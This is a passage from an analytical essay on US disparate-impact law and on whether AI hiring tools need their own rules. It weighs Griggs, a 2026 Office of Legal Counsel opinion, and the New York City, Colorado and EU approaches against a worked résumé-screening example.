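In our résumé example, group B might have a lower pass rate because its members went to worse schools or had less chance to gain experience, neither of which the employer caused. In *Wards Cove* the Supreme Court worried about making employers answer for "the myriad of innocent causes" that can leave a workforce unbalanced. On this view, liability without intent makes a company responsible for injustices that other people committed.

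*Griggs* is the obvious reply to the objection that employers did not cause the disadvantage. Duke Power had not caused North Carolina's unequal schooling either. The Court required the company only to stop demanding diplomas and test scores that it could not connect to the work, not to repair the schools. If a requirement does measure ability, the established doctrine normally protects the employer even when the disparity is large. The remaining dispute is therefore about requirements that pass on an outside disadvantage while doing the employer little good, and how far to trust courts to recognise them.

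### Pressure to balance by race

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the critics' favourite case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed, but went beyond objections about policy to question whether disparate-impact law is constitutional. He wrote that it puts "a racial thumb on the scales", and that if the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate, the government cannot require employers to do so either.

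An employment lawyer writing on the Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) finds this reasoning strange because it assumes that employers will discriminate on purpose to avoid being accused of discriminating by accident. Title VII already forbids that response, and an employer worried about its test can look for a better test. The Supreme Court wrote in *Griggs* that Congress had outlawed preferences for any group, "minority or majority". Critics answer that New Haven did discriminate, regardless of what the law allowed, but one city's decision cannot show how common that reaction is.

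Scholars took the constitutional worry seriously well before the current administration did. In *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact*, Primus (2003) described a law against racially disparate impacts as a race-conscious way of moving opportunities from some groups to others, but concluded that Title VII's standard was "not now unconstitutional". The Supreme Court has become much less tolerant of race-conscious policies since then.

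### What Congress enacted

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate against people "because of" race or another protected trait, which in ordinary English refers to the employer's reason. The bill's history supports that reading. While Congress was debating it, a hearing officer in Illinois ruled against Motorola over an employment test, partly because white applicants passed it more often than Black applicants. As Heriot tells Hanania, members of Congress insisted that the federal bill would have no such effect. Senator John Tower secured the clause protecting ability tests. Hubert Humphrey, a leading sponsor of the bill, accepted an amendment about intent but called it unnecessary, since the words "because of" already implied intent.

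The EEOC took a broader view within a few years, and the Court deferred to it in *Griggs*. Courts no longer defer to agencies in this way. Morenoff (2026) notes in *Title VII's Classification Bar* that the *Griggs* opinion cited only one provision of Title VII, in a footnote and without explanation.

This argument is strong as an account of 1964, but Congress returned to the subject in 1991. It added a provision setting out when "an unlawful employment practice based on disparate impact is established", and it listed among the new Act's purposes "to confirm statutory authority" for disparate-impact suits. The Federalist Society article argues that because the provision says a violation is established "only if" certain conditions hold, it limits a claim without creating one. The logic is sound, but it means Congress carefully divided the burdens of proof for a claim that did not exist.

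The article also relies on *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), in which the Supreme Court read "discriminate against" in Title VII to mean "treat worse". But *Muldrow* concerned intentional discrimination, and the article admits that an employer making this argument should expect to lose in a trial court. The Justice Department's lawyers have not adopted the argument, and in 2026 they accepted that Congress had "acquiesced" in *Griggs*. The textual argument is stronger against Title VI and the credit law, where Congress never added anything like the 1991 provision.

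### Executive Order 14281

President Trump adopted these objections as policy on 23 April 2025. His order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), describes disparate-impact liability as "a near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" that all but requires businesses to engage in "racial balancing". It makes it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

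Trump told every agency to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact provisions, including the one Congress wrote into Title VII. He revoked the presidential approvals, dating from 1966 and 1973, that supported parts of the Justice Department's Title VI regulations, and told the attorney general to start repealing similar regulations across the government. The Justice Department, the EEOC and the agencies responsible for housing, credit and unfair business practices had 45 days to review their pending investigations and lawsuits. Agencies had 90 days to review existing court orders and settlements that rested on disparate impact. The attorney general was to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability.

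The order does not mention AI, but it covered the main theory behind the agencies' AI programme. Trump also asked for guidance to employers on giving people access to jobs whether or not they went to college. Duke Power's diploma requirement in *Griggs* had raised much the same problem, but under the order employers would be free to ignore the guidance.

The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order* accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. The criticism is fair about the supposed presumption, since a gap in outcomes alone does not win a case. The order also could not repeal a statute or stop applicants from suing under Title VII. But it showed that Heriot's point about discretion applies in both directions. Officials who can choose which unequal effects to pursue can also choose to pursue none, even where Congress has made some unlawful.

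### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

In February 2026 EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions "are constitutional as currently interpreted and applied", particularly in the EEOC's guidance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on 9 June, concludes that they are not. The Office relied on constitutional avoidance, the principle that lawyers who find one reading of a statute constitutionally doubtful should adopt a safer reading if the text reasonably allows it. It therefore did not conclude that the provisions themselves are invalid.

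On the safer reading, disparate impact is a way to expose hidden intent, so an unequal effect creates liability only when it points to a significant likelihood that the employer meant to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel drops the doctrine's other purpose, removing barriers that perpetuate past injustice.

The Office's position is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because the lower courts in that case had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate. The Office responds that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination, pointing to the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its new test. This explains why Duke Power deserved to lose, but it does not fit the Court's stated reason, that Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

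The Office then makes three "corrections", one for each step of a disparate-impact case.

| Step | Established reading | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Applicants prove that a particular practice caused the gap | They must also allege supporting facts from the start, and show that the practice, not outside factors, caused the gap |
| Justification | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Ordinary selection tools are presumptively job-related; a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
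| Alternative | Applicants show that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs | The alternative must work equally well, taking account of cost and other burdens; reasonable doubt favours the employer |

The law firm Constangy, in *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*, calls these changes "more akin to minor tweaks", though it expects the change to business necessity to matter most. That change seems more than minor. The selection tools that the Office presumes to be job-related include background checks, SAT scores, aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements. The last two are the kinds of requirement that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour relieves it of much of that burden.

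How demanding the business-necessity defence should be is open to some argument. Spiropoulos recalls that supporters of strict and lenient standards both claimed victory when the 1991 Act passed. But even under *Wards Cove*, the decision that provoked the Act, a practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". The Office of Legal Counsel would accept a practice that is merely convenient. It reads the Act as reversing *Wards Cove* only on who must persuade the court. However, Congress also said it was codifying the meaning of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, and it is hard to see how that produced a weaker defence than the one in *Wards Cove* itself.

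Under the lenient standard, employers also no longer need the validation studies described in the 1978 guidelines. The Office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with job performance, 19 for one that compares the test's content with the job, and 25 for one that shows the test measures a trait important to the job. It argues that a typical employer cannot understand such demands and that they push companies towards deciding by race. The complaint about paperwork is persuasive, but it is a better argument for simplifying the studies than for dropping them.

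The correction on causation is ambiguous in a way that could decide many cases. In our example, the cut-off clearly caused fewer people from group B to reach the recruiter. But an employer could argue that poor schools caused the gap by leaving group B with weaker résumés, and that the software merely recorded the difference. If courts had accepted this argument in *Griggs*, Duke Power might have won by blaming North Carolina's schools.

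Applicants already had to identify an alternative. The Office adds a strict test of equal effectiveness and cost, citing *Wards Cove*. But the 1991 Act directs courts to apply the law as it stood before that decision. The cited passage quotes a 1988 opinion, but only a plurality of the justices joined that part of it.

Two parts of the Office's position are also in tension. The Office treats an employer's refusal of an equally good, less discriminatory alternative as a sign of intent, but it also maintains that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who learns of a less discriminatory algorithm could therefore invite suspicion either by refusing it or by adopting it. The opinion does not explain how the employer should proceed.

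### The argument from *Callais*

Much of the support for the new reading comes from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended section 2 of the Act to forbid certain discriminatory results, and courts had read the section broadly for decades. In *Callais* the Court "updated" the framework so that a state is liable only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Anyone challenging an electoral map must also produce another that meets all of the state's legitimate goals just as well.

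The Office of Legal Counsel applies both requirements to hiring, substituting the less discriminatory practice for the alternative map. It also quotes a Supreme Court ruling issued a week earlier, *Allen v. Milligan*, on the need to resolve a tension with "our color-blind Constitution". The Office added the quotation's references to disparate impact and Title VII in brackets.

A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII Is Unconstitutional* (2026), welcomes the opinion as "earth-shattering" and as an invitation to the Court to update *Griggs* in the same way. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, calling *Callais* "inapposite" because the case concerned voting and the Fifteenth Amendment. The difference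 matters in practice because fixing an electoral map for racial vote dilution usually means drawing districts with voters' race in mind, whereas an employer can drop a useless requirement without classifying anyone by race.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a longer rebuttal that the Office mischaracterises how proof works in these cases and misreads Title VII's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They and the National Women's Law Center have the stronger argument on the statute as it stands, but the text and long-standing precedent they cite are a less reliable guide to how the Court will rule. Voting rights plaintiffs also had an amendment from Congress and decades of favourable case law, and the Court still narrowed their claims.

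### What it would mean for a résumé model

The opinion would make a résumé-ranking model very difficult to challenge, although it never mentions algorithms. Under the established reading, the employer in our example would probably need evidence that people with high scores perform better. Under the Office's reading, the employer could say that the model gives high scores to people who resemble successful employees, which is at least a plausible business reason.

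Few trained models would fail a test that catches only irrational or arbitrary practices. A model normally gives weight to a feature because the feature predicted something in the training data. If past high performers played lacrosse, the vendor could point to a correlation between lacrosse and performance, even if the correlation came from the company's past hiring choices. The employer would no longer need a validation study on new employees, which might show that the feature is useless.

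Applicants would also need facts about the software when they filed their complaint, before they could obtain the company's records through discovery. Many would not know that the software had scored them. The opinion does not discuss Title VII's exception for decision processes whose elements cannot be separated, which might help applicants challenge an opaque model.

Suppose the applicants get past these obstacles and find a second model that passes as many people from group A and raises group B's pass rate from 18% to 24%, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The employer still wins if the second model costs more to run, or if experts reasonably disagree about whether it is as accurate.

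Some claims would survive. An employer still could not use race as an input or choose a proxy in order to exclude a group, and applicants could still use statistics as evidence of intent. But the employer would not be liable for a model that reproduces an old hiring pattern without anybody noticing. The National Women's Law Center, which lists "AI resume reviews" among the barriers that keep qualified people out of work, sees that as a serious gap. Those who think the law should punish only intent can reply that an employer who innocently buys a useful tool has wronged nobody. That reply is weaker when the tool is not useful, and the Office's standard would rarely require the employer to find out whether it is.

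### What the opinion binds

The opinion guides the executive branch but does not change Title VII. The Justice Department announced that businesses could now use aptitude tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" simply because results differ between groups. That assurance covers only federal enforcement. Applicants can still sue, and judges will apply the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents. The National Women's Law Center warns that employers who follow the opinion "do so at their own risk". It cites a federal court in California that rejected another Office of Legal Counsel interpretation in March 2026, in a dispute over the CFPB's funding.

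The opinion is also limited to Title VII. The Office expressly declined to address age discrimination, because age classifications face less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. The opinion's reasoning therefore does not cover an older applicant's age-discrimination claim over a hiring algorithm.

The Supreme Court may soon address part of this dispute. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, where parents claim that the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit fewer Asian American students. According to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026), the justices will consider whether a group allegedly targeted by such a policy must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. They could answer without ruling on *Griggs*, but Law360's *Justices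 Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the decision could affect employment cases. A win for the parents could make it easier to challenge neutral policies that a public body adopts to change its racial balance. The Office of Legal Counsel already regards such policies as intentional discrimination.

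## The case that existing law is enough and AI needs no rules of its own

In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, supports civil rights enforcement against biased software but opposes new rules for AI. He was writing about bills in a dozen states that resembled a law Colorado passed in 2024. The bills would apply wherever AI was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or insurance.

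Ball points out that discrimination by software is already illegal. Companies catch some biased systems in testing, as Amazon did with its résumé program. When they miss one, he argues, civil rights and consumer protection law can remedy the harm afterwards. The bills would add duties before any harm occurs. A business would have to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for every covered use of AI. Developers would have to write risk management plans too, and give customers the information needed for their assessments.

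It was also unclear which uses the bills covered. Suppose an employer asks ChatGPT to filter résumés. A person still chooses whom to hire, but reads only the résumés ChatGPT selected. Or suppose the employer promotes a job on social media and the platform's algorithm shows the advert mostly to white and Asian men. Ball could not tell whether the employer would need an impact assessment for its advertising. After months of meetings, Colorado's task force reported "firm disagreement" over what "substantial factor" should mean. Courts face a similar question under Title VII, because applicants must prove that a practice caused a gap. But courts answer it after the fact, with evidence about one practice, whereas the bills would make every business answer it in advance.

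Ball also doubts that algorithmic discrimination does enough harm to justify these duties. He cites a *Washington Post* survey of police departments that found eight false arrests due to facial recognition errors, and the charges were dropped in all eight cases. The survey is weak evidence about hiring or lending, and it could include only the errors that came to light. His other main example is a hospital algorithm like Optum's, which he calls poorly designed, but he asks whether it merits a law like the EU's. This example weakens his case because existing law offered the patients no clear remedy.

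### What the paperwork would cost

Ball concludes that the bills' modest benefits would not justify their costs. To gauge those costs, he uses an estimate of the EU AI Act's effect that he attributes to CEPS, a Brussels think tank. He writes that compliance could add as much as 17% to a company's AI spending, though 5–15% is more typical. He notes that the estimate predates ChatGPT.

The 17% comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. They imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated the annual cost of meeting five proposed requirements:

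- Training data: €2,763
- Documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- Provision of information: €3,627
- Human oversight: €7,764
- Robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The total is €29,277, or 17.2% of the development cost, for a company that does none of this already. Allowing for existing good practice and learning over time, Renda and colleagues estimated that it would fall to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025. They assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk and have to meet the requirements. Excluding outside legal advice lowered the estimate, as did pricing staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at a workshop considered too little for AI specialists. Certification, where the law required it, would cost extra.

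Ball appears to have misread the 5–15% range. In its impact assessment, the European Commission used that range for the share of AI applications the law would cover, not the share of spending that would go to compliance. It put the compliance cost per covered system at roughly 4–5%, lower than the study's figure because it treated accuracy testing as normal business practice and counted human oversight as a cost to the user.

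If covered systems cost about as much as others, multiplying the cost per system by the share of systems covered gives a rough cost as a share of all AI spending.

| Estimate | Cost per covered system | Share of systems covered | Share of all AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, no existing good practice | 17% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Renda and colleagues, adjusted for 2025 | 11% | 10% | 1.1% |
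| European Commission | 4–5% | 5–15% | 0.2–0.75% |
| Ball | – | – | 5–15%, at most 17% |

On these assumptions, Ball's figures are several times too high. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar mistake in 2021. Its report, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also predicted costs of up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized company with one high-risk system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the center had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, which "grossly exaggerates" the cost. CEPS also suspected that the €400,000 was the sum of CEPS's own top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, and a year's maintenance at €71,400. Only a company with no such system would pay the full amount.

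In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller responded, with some justification, that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems the law treats as high-risk. Voss questioned the 10% assumption from inside the European Parliament in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), and CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge it.

Ball's argument is stronger for chatbots. A percentage of a €170,000 development budget is a poor guide to the costs of a small employer that pays a few hundred dollars a year for a chatbot and uses it to sort résumés. The Commission estimated that human oversight, where a use required it, would cost the user €5,000–8,000 a year, which would be many times what this employer pays for the software. General-purpose chatbots could also greatly increase the number of covered uses, as Ball warns.

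More recent European figures are inconclusive. The trade group DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The European Commission originally estimated €100–500 million, but in 2025 it warned that delays and missing technical standards could significantly raise costs. None of these figures measures the cost of an American law, and Colorado has since narrowed its own, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

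### Why new technology might not need new law

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson makes a broader argument that does not depend on compliance costs. He says people greet inventions, from the printing press to the lift to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. He thinks most of that legislation is unnecessary because general rules about fraud, contracts and injury already apply to new tools, and judges can adapt them case by case.

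Dickinson also doubts that legislators can write good rules for a technology that is still changing, because they have to guess how it will develop and lack the detailed knowledge scattered among the people who build and use it. Amending a rule can be so slow and legally risky that agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which he considers less accountable. Large companies have the strongest motive to shape the rules, and officials may enforce them selectively. He does not rule out new law, but thinks changes should be "rare, modest, and general".

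Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) is a well-known defence of dealing with harm after it happens. Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, because laws built around worst-case scenarios prevent the experiments that would show whether the fears were justified.

Colorado gives some support to the worry that AI rules favor large companies. Fortune (2024) reported that the bigger AI companies had more or less accepted proposals like Colorado's, while a group of smaller local companies said that only giants, not start-ups, could manage the requirements. Renda and colleagues estimated that a European company with 50 employees and no quality management system would spend €216,000–319,000 in its first year to bring one regulated product to market. However, their estimate includes outside audits, which the European Commission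 did not plan to require for hiring software.

Civil rights law fits Dickinson's theory only in part. Title VII is general, and it still applies even though hiring methods have changed since 1964. But Congress had to create it by statute, rather than judges developing it case by case from older principles, because the common law largely left private employers free to reject workers because of their race. Selective enforcement is not unique to technology rules either. Heriot makes the same complaint about the EEOC's use of disparate impact.

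### The complaint that guidance said too little

Even if existing law is enough, employers need to know what it requires of them. Bradford Kelley and Andrew Rogers argue in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (Harvard Journal on Legislation) that federal agencies failed to tell them. They say the agencies' statements did "little more than confirm the obvious", namely that existing laws apply to AI.

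Critics fault how the agencies worked. The EEOC and other labour agencies issued nonbinding documents without asking for public comment, and so missed the chance to learn from people who understood the technology. The EEOC held one public hearing on workplace AI, in January 2023, and heard from no vendor developing the tools. When the Labor Department issued a bulletin on AI and wages in 2024, it overlooked the fact that most employers buy their software from someone else.

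Kelley and Rogers also found that the EEOC had contradicted itself. It argued in court briefs that vendors could be liable for discriminatory software, but at a training session in March 2024 it told employers, "you will be on the hook, not the vendor". An employer negotiating a contract for a résumé program would want to know which was right. In one of the cases, the judge did not mention the EEOC's brief in the opinion.

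It is fair to say that the joint statements stated the obvious, since they gave companies nothing new to do. That criticism is too harsh for the EEOC's disability document, which described specific ways a chatbot or a timed test could break the law. A more serious problem is that the EEOC's 2023 document on Title VII did not address how to show that a model is job-related. The EEOC could have invited comments on that question even without the power to issue binding rules.

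Kelley and Rogers think agencies that have not used their existing powers well have a weak claim to new ones. But their evidence also counts against relying on existing law alone. If employers still could not tell lawful uses of AI from unlawful ones after several years of guidance, a general statute had not given them the clarity its defenders promise.

### How much of existing law to keep

Opponents of Colorado's approach disagree about what existing law should forbid. The small Colorado companies called algorithmic discrimination a critical problem and proposed strengthening the state's anti-discrimination laws instead. The digital rights group EFF wants "vigorous enforcement of civil rights laws" because high-risk AI systems often have an unfair disparate impact. EFF worries that Colorado's law could hinder that enforcement. A company that followed the law would be legally presumed to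 have taken reasonable care, which might make discrimination harder to prove.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects to disparate-impact liability itself. *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* criticizes the 2024 law because it would treat statistical patterns as discrimination without proof of intent. It quotes Governor Jared Polis, who signed the law but wrote that anti-discrimination laws "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct". That describes federal employment law poorly, because it has expressly included disparate impact since 1991.

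Ball dismisses "disparate impact" theories as one of the "American center-left quirks" that the state bills added to a European model. He does not say whether he would also remove them from the older statutes. His argument depends heavily on the answer, because if he would, relying on existing law would leave many people harmed by unintended bias without a remedy.

### Who would enforce it

A remedy after harm also works only if someone pursues it. About ten weeks after Ball published his essay, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The case for relying on existing law is much weaker when the government has decided not to enforce part of it.

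Defenders can answer that even when federal agencies don't act, rejected applicants and tenants can sue on their own, and states can bring cases, as Massachusetts did against the lender Earnest. Product rules need willing enforcers too. Colorado's 2024 law left enforcement to the state attorney general, and an attorney general with no interest in discrimination cases may not want to read impact assessments either.

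This answer works best for jobs and housing. In credit, the right to sue over disparate impact is disputed, and under Title VI individuals cannot sue over it. EFF illustrates the difference with biometric privacy, where people in Illinois and Texas have similar legal rights, but those in Illinois benefit far more because they can sue violators themselves. Ball, by contrast, lists the private right to sue among the drawbacks of some of the state bills, on the grounds that Americans are so litigious. He is objecting to new lawsuits rather than existing ones. Still, anyone who wants fewer duties before harm occurs, at a time when agencies are retreating, has to accept that enforcement afterwards will depend more on private lawsuits.

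In those lawsuits, it is hard to see how a model reached its results. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that neither the EU's AI Act nor a ban on state AI laws deals with this opacity. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Herbosch would instead add a few narrow duties, such as keeping good documentation, to existing liability and discrimination law. Ball and Dickinson would presumably resist these duties as new rules for AI. But the duties could make existing law easier to use, since an applicant who obtained a model's test records could begin to build a case from them.

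## The case for product rules that apply before harm

The documentation duties that Herbosch proposes would mostly help people who have already decided to sue, and supporters of product rules argue that few people ever reach that point. They want companies to look for discrimination before anyone applies, so product rules set requirements for AI systems, or for the companies that build or use them, before anyone has shown harm.

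An applicant who gets a rejection email usually cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. Farahany (2025), in *When AI Discrimination Happens 1.1 Billion Times*, calls this a catch-22, because people who don't know that software harmed them will not complain about it. Even an applicant who suspected the software would learn little from one rejection. In our résumé example, the program also rejected 700 of the 1,000 applicants from group A, and only the employer or the developer has the full results that show it rejected group B more often.

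A person rejected by one biased recruiter can apply elsewhere, but a program that underrates someone's résumé may underrate it at every company that uses the program. Farahany reports that Workday, which sells hiring software, serves more than 11,000 organisations, and that its tools handled 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period covered by a lawsuit. The second figure does not show how many of those rejections an algorithm decided, or whether any were unlawful. Suppose 1,000 employers used our résumé program and each had the same applicants. At each employer, 120 fewer people would pass from group B than from group A, a difference of 120,000 passes in total. A lawsuit that changed one employer's practice would leave the other 999 as they were.

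Enforcement can come years after a company starts using a harmful product, as it did with Rite Aid. According to Farahany, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020 without first testing its accuracy, even though its first supplier's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy. In one five-day period, a single photograph set off more than 900 alerts in 130 stores. The FTC brought its case in December 2023. A trial in a few stores would probably have exposed the problem within weeks.

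Before a product goes on sale, its developer is usually the only company that can test it. The developer has the training data and can compare several versions before any customer depends on one. This can work well. For example, Amazon noticed, without any applicant having to sue, that its now-abandoned résumé program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges.

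Ball cites the same episode as evidence that companies catch biased systems without a legal duty to check for bias. But Amazon was building the program for its own hiring and would have faced any lawsuits itself. A developer that sells to other employers has less reason to check carefully, because its customers carry most of the legal risk.

Testing before sale has limits too. Herbosch explains that developers of machine-learning systems often cannot predict what output a given input will produce, because they didn't write the decision procedure. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, quoted in *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, considers advance regulation necessary but, for this reason, not sufficient. The developer also doesn't know who will apply to each customer. A program that passes two groups equally often in the developer's sample might not do so at a hospital that attracts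 different applicants. Product rules therefore often require further checks once the software is in use.

### One résumé program under three laws

Suppose the employer in our example has 200 staff and uses the program to fill jobs in New York City, Denver and Dublin. The employer bought the program from a developer and did not train it on its own data. The table shows what the law in each place requires, or would have required.

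| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Colorado's 2024 act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties | Employer or employment agency | Developer and employer | Developer and employer |
| Main duties before use | Obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary | Developer documents its testing; employer writes a risk programme and an impact assessment | Developer meets design and data requirements and assesses conformity; employer arranges human oversight |
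| Repeat checks | Audit no more than a year old | Assessment every year and after major changes | Continuous monitoring |
| What applicants receive | Notice ten business days ahead | Notice; after a rejection, reasons and a chance to appeal | Notice; an explanation on request in some cases |
| Who sees the test results | The public, in summary | Attorney general, on request | Regulators, on request |
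| Penalty | Up to $500 at first, then $500–1,500 per violation | Up to $20,000 per violation; court orders | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Start of duties | January 2023 | Due February 2026; replaced before taking effect | December 2027 |

### New York City's audit

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Our program should qualify because it rejects 1,520 résumés on their scores alone, and a recruiter reads only the 480 that pass.

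The employer cannot use the program unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must check for disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex, the categories that large employers already report to the federal government. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so it could miss a filter like iTutorGroup's, which turned away older tutors. The law places no duties on the developer, although the employer may need the developer's help with the audit.

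In our example, the auditor would report pass rates of 30% and 18% and a ratio of 0.60. The employer would post a summary on its website and could then use the program, because, as Farahany points out, the city's rules require these ratios but do not set a minimum. She attributes the missing minimum to conflicts between some mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm. Those conflicts do not fully explain it, since federal agencies chose a threshold in 1978 and the city could have done the same.

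The published ratio may still have legal consequences under other laws. Local Law 144 leaves applicants' rights to sue untouched, and the ratio gives them evidence for the first step of a Title VII case. It also puts the employer on notice. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues that a company that knows its algorithm is biased will find it harder to claim that it had no better alternative, because it could have adjusted the algorithm. The audit would do little for a disparate-treatment claim, however, because knowing about an unequal effect does not amount to intending it.

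The notice requirement addresses the problem that applicants don't know about the software. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Candidates can ask for an accommodation or a different selection process, though the law's text doesn't require the employer to offer the latter.

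Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation. Thirty days would cost the employer at most $44,000, with $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29. Failing to notify candidates could cost much more, because each candidate who isn't notified counts as a separate violation. If all 2,000 applicants lived in the city and none received a notice, penalties of $500 each would total $1 million.

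### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required both the developer and the employer to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on race, sex, age, disability or another listed trait, including limited English. The word "unlawful" suggests that the legislature was asking companies to apply existing discrimination law to their own software in advance, rather than setting a new limit on unequal results. Our employer would have had to consider whether its résumé score was justified before a rejected applicant challenged it in court.

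The developer's main duty was to give the employer a summary of its training data, a description of the program's known limitations and an explanation of how it had evaluated the program for performance and discrimination before selling it. The act did not specify which tests to run. The employer then had to complete an impact assessment covering the program's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the program.

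The employer also needed a risk management programme, which the attorney general could judge against a recognised framework such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Employers with fewer than 50 staff still owed reasonable care, but they could skip the programme and the assessments if they used the software as intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on any suitable assessment from the developer.

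The reporting duties were the act's best remedy for repeated errors. If the developer learned from its own tests that the program had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, or received a credible report of it from a customer, it had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and to every customer it knew of. So if one employer in Denver found a defect, all 1,000 employers could learn of it without 1,000 lawsuits. But this depended on the developer concluding that its own product had discriminated unlawfully. A developer that believed its score was job-related could look at a ratio of 0.60 and decide it had nothing to report.

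Applicants would have received more information than in New York. The act required an employer that rejected an applicant to explain the main reasons, how much the program had contributed, what kind of data it used and where the data came from. Applicants could correct errors in the data and appeal, with a human reviewing the decision where technically feasible. The act gave them no right to see the impact assessment. The attorney general could demand it, but it was exempt from the state's open-records law.

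Applicants could not sue under the act either, because only the attorney general could enforce it. A summary by the New Mexico Legislature lists fines and injunctions as the penalties. The presumption of reasonable care that worried EFF applied only in the attorney general's cases, so an employer could not have used it against an applicant suing under Title VII.

Colorado never put these duties into effect. Alston & Bird (2026) describe a replacement bill that keeps notices, corrections and human review but drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments.

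### The EU's product-safety approach

The EU AI Act regulates hiring software much as European law regulates lifts or medical devices. The developer has to show that the product meets set requirements before selling it, and nobody has to prove that it has harmed anyone. The Act covers hiring tools because they "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", according to Recital 57 in its preamble.

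Our résumé program would count as high-risk in Europe. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, includes software that ranks CVs by comparing them with past hiring data, even when recruiters can override the ranking. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns that adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification. The Commission also counts software that targets job adverts at particular social media users as high-risk, whereas Ball could not tell whether the American bills covered such advertising. Interview schedulers and tools that help candidates tailor their own CVs fall outside the high-risk rules.

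The developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical documentation and make the system record its operation automatically. It must write instructions for employers and design the program so that a person can oversee and override it. It must also test accuracy and examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. For our program, the developer would have to ask whether the past employees who "did well" came mostly from group A, and whether their success reflected ability or the company's old habits. New York's audit would reveal the resulting gap but would not require anyone to trace it to the data.

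Before selling the program, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets these requirements. For hiring software, the developer can do the check itself, without the independent auditor that New York requires. A developer that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to have complied, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

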